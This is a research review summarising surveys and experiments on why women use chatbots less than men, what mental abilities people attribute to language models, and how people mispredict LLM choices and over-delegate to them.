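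Other attitudes in the survey, like self-rated knowledge, may be effects of using a chatbot as well as causes. Women were less likely than men to find ChatGPT enjoyable, to keep trying after a poor answer (55% of women and 71% of men) or to believe that it improved their grades. Holding all the attitudes and background characteristics constant reduced the gap in regular use from 15 points to 0.8. But people who use a chatbot every day have more reason to learn to enjoy it, and those who don't enjoy it tend to stop.

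### Worry about harm to society

In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski argue that many women hold back from using AI because they take its social risks more seriously than men do, and that this may be a reasonable response to real harms. They used a British government survey with 4,225 respondents in 2023 and 4,947 in 2024. They measured perceived risk as the share of four risks that a person selected: harm to mental health, the climate, data privacy and jobs. They compared this measure with frequent personal use of AI (at least once a week).

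In 2024 the gap was much wider than average among people who worried about mental health. The rates for men and women explain why.

| Respondents in 2024 | Women who use AI weekly | Men who use AI weekly | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14.7% | 20.4% | 5.7 |
| See a risk to mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 19.5 |
| See a risk to data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 |
| See a risk to the climate | 18.7% | 27.8% | 9.1 |
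| See a risk to jobs | 11.9% | 18.7% | 6.9 |
| See a risk of disinformation | 12.4% | 16.0% | 3.6 |
| See a problem with accountability | 15.2% | 17.1% | 1.9 |
| Believe AI is a big risk to society | 15.2% | 21.2% | 6.0 |

Women who worried about AI's effects on mental health used AI about as often as other women. The gender gap among people with this worry is wide because the men used AI far more than other men. Heavy use may lead to the worry, if users notice effects on themselves or people they know. The figures for data privacy fit the theory better, since women who worried about privacy used AI less than other women, while men's use hardly differed.

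Of the 11 AI risks that the researchers list, the index uses the four with the widest gender gaps. The gap was narrower than average among people worried about disinformation, accountability or AI's effect on creativity, and close to average among those who thought AI was a big risk to society. If the researchers picked the four risks after looking at the gaps, the index would exaggerate the role of worry.

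The researchers report their most striking gap, more than 45 points, among people who both saw a risk to mental health and rated their understanding of AI highly. They looked at many combinations and allowed groups as small as 50 people, so some very wide gaps would appear by chance.

Stephany and Duszynski next used random forests to test how well the index predicts use. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses a random part of the data and sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they have a degree. The researchers built separate forests for men and women in three age groups and measured how much the predictions depended on each characteristic.

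Among people aged 18 to 35, perceived risk was the second most important characteristic for women and the fifth for men. It came first for both at 36 to 50, and among people over 50 it came first for women and second for men. The forests predicted use only moderately well, scoring 0.61 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The importance rankings also don't show whether a worry goes with more use or less. Among men, for example, worry about mental health went with more use.

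The last part of the study uses a method the researchers call parametric score matching to compare statistical twins. The survey had different respondents each year, so they paired each 2023 respondent with someone from 2024 of the same gender and similar age, education and occupation. They then counted the pairs in which the 2024 twin used AI more. Among young women, the 2024 twin used AI more in 34% of pairs where she was also more optimistic about AI's effect on society, and in 14% of the other pairs. For young men, the figures were 38% and 22%. The gap between pairs where the 2024 twin understood AI better and the other pairs was larger among young men (46% against 19%) than among young women (31% against 18%).

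The researchers take this to mean that optimism matters more for young women and understanding more for young men. The results for optimism hardly support this, because the difference was 20 points for women and 16 for men. Only the women's result was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two results differ from each other. And because the twins are different people, a twin may be more optimistic as a result of using AI. Stephany and Duszynski say that the comparison can't identify cause and effect.

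The American survey from the Bank for International Settlements gives the theory mixed support. Women had less trust in AI relative to humans than men did, most clearly in medicine, and were less convinced of its benefits. But they did not seem more afraid of its risks. Men and women were almost equally worried about data breaches and the abuse of personal data, and men put the chance of losing their job to AI slightly higher than women did (11% against 8%).

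### Rules against using AI

Carvajal and colleagues also asked the Norwegian students to imagine taking a course on environmental policy. They told a random half that the professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT, and the rest that the professor forbade it. The students then rated how likely they were to use it throughout the course.

| Professor's rule | Men likely to use ChatGPT | Women likely to use ChatGPT | Gap in points |
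|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 87.3% | 82.8% | 4.5 (could be due to chance) |
| Forbidden | 66.7% | 45.6% | 21.1 |

The ban widened the gap by 16.6 points. The researchers randomly assigned each student a rule to read, so the rule caused the difference in their answers. The students also had very similar schooling, because the school offers a single main programme with mostly compulsory courses, and the researchers recruited them in compulsory lectures. Women with the highest admission grades reacted most strongly to the ban.

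The main weakness is that the course was imaginary and the students reported only what they would do. Women may be less willing than men to admit that they would break a rule, even in an anonymous survey. Carvajal and colleagues reply that such reluctance would not easily explain why the best students reacted most. It might, though, if the best students care most about appearing honest. Every group in the experiment was also given a rule, so the results can't show whether a permissive policy would narrow the gap where there is currently no rule about AI.

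In December 2023 the school published clear guidelines on how students could use generative AI, which allows a partial check on real behaviour. Among students surveyed before then, more men than women used it "all the time". Among those surveyed in 2024, there was no such gap. But the later group was smaller and made up of different students, so the guidelines may not be the reason. Men remained more likely to pay for a subscription. Across the whole sample, 23% of men and 11% of women had one. This is more direct evidence of a gap in paid use than the time people spend on different websites.

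The same explanation may not apply at work. In Denmark, men were more likely than women to say that their employer's restrictions kept them from using ChatGPT. If women were more obedient to such restrictions, one would expect the opposite. Women may have mentioned restrictions less because many of them never wanted to use ChatGPT, but the Danish answers still don't directly support the idea that women are more obedient. The risks also differ between a student who ignores a ban on ChatGPT and an employee who pastes confidential records into it.

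### Free time and reputation

Seo and Chung give two more explanations in *When AI Met Gender*. Women do more unpaid care work, which leaves them less time to learn new skills, and people judge women who use AI to be less competent. Lack of time could explain part of the gap among parents. It is unlikely to explain all of the gap between men and women, because the Norwegian students, few of whom probably had children, also had a 15-point gap in regular use.

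Evidence is mixed on whether women are penalized for using AI at work. Carvajal and colleagues asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to score invented job candidates, some of whom listed expertise in generative AI and some expertise in Microsoft Office. Women with top grades scored 7.6% higher when they listed AI expertise, while men gained no similar advantage. This result doesn't rule out a penalty at work, because managers may welcome AI skills on a CV and still think less of a report once they learn that a woman wrote it with ChatGPT.

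### Which explanations fit the narrowing by 2026

The evidence on rules comes closest to showing a cause of the gender gap, but it concerns intentions rather than actual use. The Danish experiment measured actual use, and it counts against the explanation that people don't know how much time AI can save. The Kenyan studies show that a gap can persist when everyone receives the same offer, but they don't show how much access matters. The evidence on knowledge and on worry about society is correlational, so differences in use may as easily be the cause as the result.

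Between 2024 and early 2026, the gap between American men and women in any chatbot use nearly closed, although more men than women still used chatbots daily. Access is unlikely to have caused this change, since ChatGPT had a free version throughout. Access may matter more in countries where women are less likely than men to own a phone.

Growing familiarity fits the American figures well. People learn about a tool as their friends and colleagues start to use it, so women who began later could catch up without changing their attitudes. The Norwegian survey shows a similar pattern between year groups. In a first-year course, 34% of women used AI at least occasionally, compared with at least 85% of women in later years, and most of the gap in regular use came from the first-year students. But Ethier reports that the worldwide relative gap stopped narrowing in early 2025, which familiarity alone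 would not explain.

Worry about AI's effects explains the difference between men and women less well. According to Park, American women were still more sceptical than men about AI's impact on their lives in February 2026, when nearly equal shares of both used chatbots. Scepticism therefore doesn't keep many more women than men from using them at all. It could still explain why women use them less often, but showing this would require evidence that sceptical users, rather than women in general, use chatbots less.

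The gap between men and women may have narrowed at work and in education partly because employers and schools replaced bans with guidelines. In Britain, the gap in frequent work use shrank between 2023 and 2024, while the gap in private use, to which such rules don't apply, grew slightly in percentage points. This fits that explanation, but the survey didn't record what each employer allowed. Looser rules also can't easily explain a narrowing gap in overall use, since anyone can use a chatbot at home.

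A trial could separate the effects of familiarity and rules. An employer could give some teams explicit permission to use AI, others training, others both and the rest neither, and compare how much the men and women in each team used it. Carvajal and colleagues chose an imaginary course because they doubted that many institutions would agree to randomise a ban. Permission and training would be easier to offer, and the employer's AI usage logs would record what people did rather than what they intended.

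## Which mental abilities people attribute to language models

In recent surveys, people credit LLMs with some ability to reason much more readily than with feelings. These results don't show how many people believe that an LLM "thinks like a person", because the phrase can mean several things. Psychologists study part of this belief as mental-state attribution, which means crediting a system with mental abilities such as reasoning, intention, feeling or consciousness. Their surveys measure what people believe, not whether LLMs have these abilities.

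### Four meanings of "thinks like a person"

Someone who says that a chatbot thinks like a person may mean that it seems human-like in conversation, that it can reason, that it has feelings or conscious experiences, or that it reaches its answers by the same process as a human.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does talking to it feel human-like? | Yes, moderately | It jokes, apologises and picks up hints |
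| Can it reason? | Yes | It found a contradiction between two clauses of a contract |
| Does it have feelings or conscious experiences? | No | Its apologies are phrases it learned from text |
| Does it reach answers as a person does? | No | Nobody learns a language by reading billions of pages |

These answers don't contradict each other, and other combinations are possible too. Someone might believe that ChatGPT reasons step by step exactly as people do but feels nothing, or that it has feelings but works in a way no human mind does.

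People often link ability with feeling. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed American adults and AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, through perceptions and feelings. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to perform as well as a human therapist, judge or author of complex books, which gives them a reason to infer feeling from skill.

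Beliefs about how language models work have received less attention. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* uses the term "Theory of Machine" for people's beliefs about how an intelligent system works, what information it uses and what it can do. According to the article, people fall back on what they know about humans when a system is too complex to understand. None of the survey results below directly measures the belief that machines think like people. A question about reasoning comes closest, but a person can answer yes and still think that the machine reasons differently from people. Asking people to predict an LLM's choices is a more direct test.

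### What Americans believed in 2023 and 2024

The best-known surveys on AI consciousness are from 2023 and 2024, so they describe reactions to much weaker chatbots than those of late 2026. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents about ChatGPT in July 2023. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a new sample's answers to the same question a year later. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which was conducted once in 2021 and twice in 2023 with samples of adults matched to the American census.

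| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, main survey | April–May 2023 | 1,169 US adults | Are any robots or AIs that currently exist sentient? | 18.8% yes, 42.2% no, 39.0% not sure |
| AIMS, supplement | May–July 2023 | 1,099 US adults | How far can LLMs think analytically, and have feelings? (0–100) | Averages of 57.7 and 31.9 |
| Colombatto and Fleming | July 2023 | 300 US residents | Does ChatGPT have conscious experiences? (1–100) | 33% chose 1, the minimum; average 25.6 |
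| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 825 US adults | How likely is it that an AI system has subjective experience now? | Median 5% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 582 AI researchers | The same | Median 1% |
| Colombatto and colleagues | July–August 2024 | 410 US adults on Prolific | Does ChatGPT have conscious experiences? (1–100) | 43% chose 1; average 21.5, median 6 |

Live Science reported the 2023 result for ChatGPT under the headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, which overstates the data. Two thirds of respondents chose a number above 1, but choosing 2 only meant not ruling consciousness out. In the 2024 survey, 57% chose a number above 1, yet half of all respondents chose 6 or less. Those who chose a number above 1 gave an average of about 37, still on the sceptical side of the scale. Dreksler and colleagues' survey of the American public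 also found widespread scepticism, although it asked for a probability rather than a rating. The median answer was 5%, and a minority who gave much higher figures raised the average to 16%.

People who doubt that today's systems have experiences may still think future machines could. The same public sample gave a median 30% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and 60% by 2100. The AI researchers' medians were 25% and 70%.

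People attribute more reasoning than feeling to language models wherever researchers ask about both. Colombatto and colleagues had participants rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states. Those related to intelligence, such as planning, memory and reasoning, averaged 59 out of 100, while those related to experience, such as fear, pleasure and guilt, averaged 12. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues asked 470 Americans in November 2024 to rate LLMs on 40 abilities, from 1 to 7. Cognitive abilities averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and bodily ones 1.12. On a scale from 0 to 100, the cognitive and emotional averages would be 60 and 12.5, almost the same as in the earlier study.

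AIMS respondents gave LLMs a similar score for thinking to respondents in the other two studies, but a much higher score for feelings, at 32. Those two studies recruited through Prolific, whose members tend to be familiar with technology, and averaged ratings of many specific states instead of asking about "feelings" in general. Either difference could explain the gap, as could the year between the surveys.

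Chen and colleagues formed their three groups with a factor analysis, which puts together abilities that the same people tend to rate alike. "Reasoning about things" and "remembering things" fell into the cognitive group. "Having thoughts" fell into the emotional group, along with "having intentions", "holding beliefs" and "being self-aware". Participants thus treated having thoughts as more like having an inner life than solving a problem. A survey that asks whether an LLM "thinks" could therefore get quite different answers depending on which of these meanings respondents have in mind.

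In these surveys, people did not steadily attribute more mental abilities to AI as chatbots improved. Between 2021 and 2023, the AIMS ratings of AI in general rose from 62.7 to 67.1 for analytical thinking and from 33.7 to 36.5 for feelings, but the share who thought some AI was already sentient did not change significantly. Ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness were lower in 2024 than in 2023, which Colombatto and colleagues suspect is because the samples differed. When Chen and colleagues repeated part of their survey in August 2025, ratings for cognitive abilities had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22, while those for emotional abilities had hardly changed. (Both cognitive figures are higher than 4.60 because the repeat used only ten of the 40 abilities.) Cognitive ratings may have fallen because people had become more familiar with LLMs' mistakes, but the researchers had also changed how they screened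 participants.

### Users' answers in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Elon University in North Carolina surveyed people who use LLMs, rather than the whole public. The survey covered 500 adult users from a representative American panel, with a margin of error of about 5 points, and asked whether the LLM they used most "acts like it" does certain things. *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025), from the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives the first results, and *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) gives the full answers.

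| The LLM acts like it… | Much of the time | Some of the time | A small amount of the time | Not at all | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands you | 13% | 27% | 30% | 19% | 11% |
| Shows the capacity to think and reason | 14% | 25% | 31% | 18% | 13% |
| Makes moral judgments about right and wrong | 7% | 18% | 17% | 33% | 24% |

The centre's summary gives 39% for thinking and reasoning, which counts only the first two columns. Adding those who saw it a small amount of the time raises the figure to 69%. Both figures are correct, but they would produce very different headlines.

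Fewer users saw signs of emotion, with 22% saying that their LLM ever seemed to express empathy and 11% sadness. But 49% thought the LLMs they used were smarter than themselves. Since only 39% saw thinking and reasoning at least some of the time, at least about one user in ten considered an LLM smarter than themselves without seeing it reason that often. They may have been judging how much it knows or how good its answers are, rather than how it arrives at them.

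In December 2025, Enock and Margetts asked the weekly users in their British panel how human-like their interactions with LLMs typically felt. 12.1% said not at all, 44.9% slightly, 36.2% moderately and 5.3% completely. The question was about how the conversations felt, so the answers don't show which mental abilities these users think LLMs have. A quarter perceived the chatbots they used as more male than female and 16% as more female than male, while 47% perceived no gender.

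Elon's next survey, conducted in May 2026 and described in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), covered 1,000 people who used AI for emotional or social purposes. Such users made up 27% of American adults online. Among those surveyed, 43% agreed that AI "understands me as a person" and 36% that it "cares about my well-being" (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). Thirty-one percent considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said the relationship was more complicated than that.

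These are among the most recent figures on the subject, but they describe the people most likely to see a chatbot as a companion. If nobody outside this group agreed, the 43% would be about 12% of adults online, and the 36% about 10%. The true shares are probably higher, since some people who use AI only for work, or not at all, may hold the same beliefs. The figures also can't show a change since 2025, because the people and the questions were different.

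### Wording, uncertainty and metaphor

Asking about "AI" instead of LLMs can change the results of surveys of belief as well as surveys of use. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans in February 2026 what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% mentioned chatbots, 6% generative AI or LLMs, and 8% robots or science fiction. People who picture a film robot may attribute more mental abilities to AI than people who picture a chatbot that drafts emails. In the 2023 AIMS surveys, "robots/AIs" scored 67 for analytical thinking and LLMs scored 58.

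The definitions shown to respondents may have contributed to that difference. Anthis and colleagues described robots and AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans" and LLMs as algorithms that recognise, summarise and generate text. The first definition includes the word "intelligent", while the second sounds mechanical. Different people also answered the two surveys, so the effect of the definition can't be separated from the effect of the subject. The question on sentience was even broader. It covered any AI in existence, so someone who believes that ChatGPT feels nothing could still answer yes with a secret laboratory system in mind.

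The verb in the survey question also matters. In 2025, Elon asked whether an LLM "acts like it" shows the capacity to think and reason. A user who thinks it only imitates reasoning can say yes. People answering the 2026 questionnaire said whether they agreed that AI "has the capacity to think and reason", which is a claim about the system itself. Asking the same people both questions would show how often they believe a system seems to think and reason but lacks the capacity to do so.

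"Consciousness" causes a different problem, because specialists and the public use the word differently. Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, distinguish phenomenal consciousness (what it is like to have an experience, such as pain) from access consciousness (having information available for reasoning, reporting and controlling action). Someone thinking of access consciousness might call ChatGPT conscious because it can use what they typed a minute ago. In the ratings collected by Colombatto and colleagues, participants who gave ChatGPT a higher score for consciousness also tended to give it higher scores for feelings and, less strongly, for intelligence, which suggests that people mix the two meanings.

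The share of people who believe in AI sentience also depends on how a survey counts those who are unsure. Leaving out the 39% who chose "not sure" in the AIMS survey raises the share who said yes from 19% to 31%. If everyone had been forced to choose, the result could have been anywhere from 19% to 58%. Rating scales usually hide this uncertainty. Someone who has no idea whether an LLM has feelings may choose 50, which then counts toward the average as a moderately strong belief. In Elon's 2025 survey, more people were unsure about moral judgment (24%) than about reasoning (13%).

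Missing options can also distort forecasts. Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents for the chance that AI would have subjective experience by a given year, and others for the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The second version had no "never" option, although half of the public sample put the chance that AI will never have subjective experience at 25% or more. Any year these people gave for 90% would contradict that view. The researchers warn that the missing option may have produced earlier and less reliable dates, though the two versions did not differ significantly after the researchers fitted a complete forecast to each person's answers.

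Many people may not mean their answers literally. People say that a car "doesn't want to start" without believing that it has wishes. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review of research on artificial agents, which found that users often attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems don't have them. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found something similar among users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. Even people in relationships with chatbots denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities.

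Such answers should not all be treated as figures of speech, either. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that some people attribute minds to AI for fun or as part of a role-play, but that a significant number may really mean it. Comments in Elon's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) show how hard it is to tell. One person trusted AI because "he's completely aware of who I am". Another called it "like a friend" because it gave understanding and advice and helped with emails and job applications. The first sounds literal and the second more like a comparison, but only a follow-up question could settle what either person meant.

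Chiarella and colleagues cite evidence that people may form their judgments about AI consciousness only when asked, and that their answers depend on how and when researchers ask. A small difference between two surveys is therefore weak evidence that people have changed their minds.

### A video that presents LLMs as companions

People see a mind in a chatbot partly because of the text it produces. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which emotional language and comments on its own thinking did more to make an LLM seem conscious than apparent knowledge did. The same cue made some respondents more inclined to see consciousness and others less.

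Chen and colleagues tested whether attributions also depend on what people hear about LLMs. They randomly assigned the 470 participants to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three shared a narrator, an introduction and an explanation of how LLMs learn from data. One video then presented LLMs as machines by explaining how they generate text, another as tools suited to certain tasks, and the third as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated the 40 abilities from 1 to 7.

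| Abilities | After the companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings for cognitive and emotional abilities by about half a point each. It did not persuade most people that LLMs have emotions, since the rating for emotional abilities was still near the bottom of the scale, at 2.15. The other two videos made no clear difference. The companion video had the same effect on a new sample of 604 people in August 2025.

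Participants were randomly assigned to videos, so the companion message caused the difference in answers. It is less clear whether the message changed what people believed. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five of the 40 abilities that the video mentioned, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard. But they answered only minutes after watching the video and could have guessed which answers fitted its message. The experiment also can't show how much advertising or news coverage affects attributions outside the laboratory, where people hear many conflicting messages over months or years.

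In the second study, some participants used an LLM's answers to factual questions before they rated its abilities. Half of these answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had used the answers gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not (5.41 against 5.83). The tool video group showed a similar drop, but across all four groups the difference could be due to chance. Using unreliable answers may therefore reduce the effect of the message, but the evidence is weak.

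### Attributions and trust in advice

Psychologists study these attributions partly because a person who sees a mind in a chatbot might trust it too much. Colombatto and colleagues asked their 410 participants 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they were told was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had done the task earlier, so it was right about 62% of the time, no more often than the participants themselves. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58% of the time, which left their accuracy almost unchanged.

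People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. Among those who saw little feeling in it, an intelligence rating 10 points higher went with switching to its advice about 3 percentage points more often. People who gave it higher ratings for feelings took its advice slightly less often. Ratings of consciousness had a correlation of −0.10 with taking advice, too weak to show a clear relationship. But the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no relationship than if people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious followed its advice more.

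Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more often. Their stated trust alone would have suggested that belief in AI consciousness makes people rely more on chatbots.

In this experiment, the researchers varied only details such as the order of the two tasks and the advice each person saw. They did not assign people's beliefs about ChatGPT, so the results don't show that crediting an LLM with intelligence makes people follow its advice. People who know little about populations might both admire ChatGPT and have more reason to follow its advice, or a general liking for technology might make people more likely to do both.

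The companion video comes closer to a causal test, because it raised attributions in a randomly chosen group. In their second study, Chen and colleagues gave participants eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Participants agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video and between 74% and 76% of the time in the other groups, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the machine video made people more careful with self-contradictory answers. They agreed with 57% of these, compared with 62% across all groups.

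The mental abilities people attribute to LLMs could still affect how much they rely on them. The companion video raised ratings of both intelligence and feelings, which were associated with opposite behaviour in the population task, so two real effects could have cancelled out. The video may also have made LLMs seem less dependable. In the first study, people who watched it reported less trust in LLMs' outputs than people who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7).

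Both experiments used factual questions with little at stake. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that beliefs about emotion may matter more when people want advice on relationships or mental health. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings might follow its advice about a marriage even if they ignore its answer about the population of Colombia.

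## Whether people expect language models to decide and err as humans do

People's stated beliefs about a chatbot's mind may not match how they expect it to behave. Someone can deny that ChatGPT thinks and still assume that it will struggle with the problems people find hard, or be as careful with money as they are. Economists therefore ask people to predict what an LLM will do and pay them for accuracy, so participants earn less if they answer carelessly or just repeat a general opinion about machines. Researchers can also check a prediction against what the model did, but they can't yet check an answer about machine consciousness.

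These experiments show that people often expect LLMs to choose and fail more like humans than the models actually do. In other experiments, people treat LLMs as different from humans, for example as more rational opponents in a game. Most of these results are compatible because they concern different expectations.

### Predicting GPT-4o's choices

For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2026), He, Shorrer and Xia recruited 300 Americans through Prolific in January 2025. Participants first made nine choices for real money, using tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. In two they decided how much to bet, and in another how many tokens would make it worth waiting 60 days for a payment instead of 30. Four were dictator games, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger, who has no say. The last two were a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more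 by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, and a guessing game, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins.

Participants then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot in the same problems. They saw the chatbot's instructions, which told it to decide for a busy human user, and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The researchers did not tell participants that the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also made it answer without reasoning first, so a chatbot with time to reason might choose differently.

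| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice | Relative prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens (35% chance of getting back three times the bet) | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| Bet from 200 tokens (50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet) | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 |
| Tokens in 60 days that are worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 |
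| Give from 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 |
| Give from 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 |
| Give from 100 tokens, recipient gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 |
| Give from 100 tokens, recipient gets half | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Guess two thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 |

Relative prediction accuracy shows whether the average prediction (*P*) is closer to the model's choice (*Y*) or to people's own average choice (*X*):

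1 − |*P* − *Y*| ÷ (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|)

The score is 1 if the prediction matches the model's choice, 0 if it matches people's own choices, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. In the first dictator game, the prediction of 31.7 was 17.2 tokens from GPT-4o's choice and 4.4 from people's. The score is therefore 1 − 17.2/21.6, or 0.20.

All nine scores are well below 0.5. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection, which means expecting an AI system's behaviour to be closer to typical human behaviour than it is. In eight of the nine problems, participants' average prediction differed from the human choice in the direction of GPT-4o's, but by far too little. In the remaining problem, the first bet, they expected the AI to bet more than people do, but it bet far less. The score ignores the direction of the difference, so this problem gets 0.15, about the same as problems in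 which participants were partly right.

Random guessing could explain part of the pattern. In four problems, including the prisoner's dilemma and the guessing game, the average prediction was close to the middle of the allowed range, as it would be if participants guessed randomly. But guessing can't explain the predictions for the dictator games. In the first one, the middle of the range was 50 tokens, which would have been almost exactly right, but participants predicted 32 on average.

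Some participants may have asked a chatbot for help, since 11% copied text from the page during the experiment. Without that 11%, the scores are even lower, between 0.05 and 0.17.

### Expecting an AI to choose as one would oneself

Generous participants expected a more generous AI than selfish ones did. This is self-projection, or expecting an AI system to choose as one would. He and colleagues measured it by how much participants' predictions rose with their own choices. In the first dictator game the estimate was 0.35, so someone who gave 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. The estimates ranged from 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.49 in the dictator game with doubled gifts. These estimates are too low because people's choices are partly random. Correcting for this in the betting and dictator games raised them to between 0.41 and 0.55.

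To test whether participants were repeating their own answers from memory, the researchers asked them for a prediction in a tenth problem, a dictator game with 200 tokens that they had not played. Participants' choices in the 100-token game explained 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their bets explained less than 4%. People therefore seem to project a trait such as generosity rather than a particular number. Memory could still play a part, since someone who remembers giving away a third of the tokens could apply the same share to the new game.

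At the end of the experiment, participants said whether they agreed that AI's decisions are on average similar to people's. Among those who did not agree, the self-projection estimates were still between 0.11 and 0.50. This supports the idea that people can deny a resemblance yet rely on it when making predictions.

People also project their own choices onto other people. In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other participants' choices instead of an AI's. Estimates of this projection ranged from 0.22 to 0.59, and projection onto the AI was on average 0.87 times as strong. But the average predictions about people were much more accurate than those about the AI. In the first dictator game, participants expected others to give 23.9 tokens on average, and the actual average was 20.1.

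Some self-projection may be reasonable, because people who don't know how others behave can treat their own choice as a small piece of evidence, and LLMs learn from text that people write. But all 300 participants in the main experiment were predicting the same number, so at least some of them relied too much on their own preferences.

Anthropomorphic projection and self-projection are separate errors. The accuracy score and the self-projection estimate add up to between 0.28 and 0.60. They would add up to 1 if people imagined the AI's choice as a mixture of only its real choice and their own. In He and colleagues' model, the remaining weight goes to what an average person would choose.

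### How both errors lead to too much delegation

People who expect an AI to choose well for them have a reason to let it decide. A mathematical model by He and colleagues gives a person three options: spend time studying a decision, decide without studying it, or leave it to an AI at no cost. The loss from a bad decision is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one the person would want.

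Suppose that a person loses 50 by studying a decision and 400 on average by deciding without studying it. Delegating to an AI whose choices miss by 10 leads to a loss of 100, so studying is the best option. But a person who notices only a fifth of the AI's bias expects it to miss by 2, for a loss of 4, so they delegate and lose 100 instead of 50.

Self-projection can cause the same mistake even if the AI chooses exactly what the average person wants. Someone whose preference is 10 away from the average would again lose 100 by delegating. With a self-projection of 0.4, they expect the AI's choice to be only 6 away from their preference and the loss to be only 36, so they delegate instead of studying.

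Improving the AI can make a person with anthropomorphic projection worse off. Suppose that the loss is the square of the miss, that deciding blind means a loss of 100, and that the person notices half of the AI's bias. If the AI misses by 21, the person expects a miss of 10.5 and a loss of about 110, and does not delegate. If a better AI misses by 19, the expected loss falls to about 90. The person now delegates if the effort of studying the decision would count as a larger loss than that, and actually loses 361. Similarly, people with very unusual preferences can end up better off than people with slightly less unusual ones, because they can tell that the AI's choice won't suit them.

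So far this is only a theory, since nobody in the experiment delegated a decision. The model also leaves out checking by the user. Someone who reviews an AI agent's plan before approving it would catch some of these errors, though reviewing takes some of the time that delegation is supposed to save.

### Judging an LLM by what people find hard

Projection can also lead people to use AI too little. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) studied whether people expect problems that are hard for humans to be hard for an LLM too. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

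In the first experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's success on these problems and 222 predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 points higher, participants' predictions were about 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants therefore relied on how hard a problem was for people about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person, although this difficulty was almost no help in predicting ChatGPT's answers.

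Participants then learned whether the person or ChatGPT had solved a different problem, and revised their prediction. A failure on an easy problem lowered their expectations more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised them more than a success on an easy one. This is sensible when judging people. Suppose strong students solve 90% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 70% and 20%. Strong students then solve hard problems three times as often as weak ones but easy problems only 1.3 times as often, so success on a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability. Weak students fail easy problems three times as often as strong ones but hard problems only twice as often, so failure on an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability. ChatGPT's failures had little to do with how hard people find a problem, so the same reasoning misled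 participants.

Making the AI seem less human helped. In a second experiment, 117 people assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then decided who should answer ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

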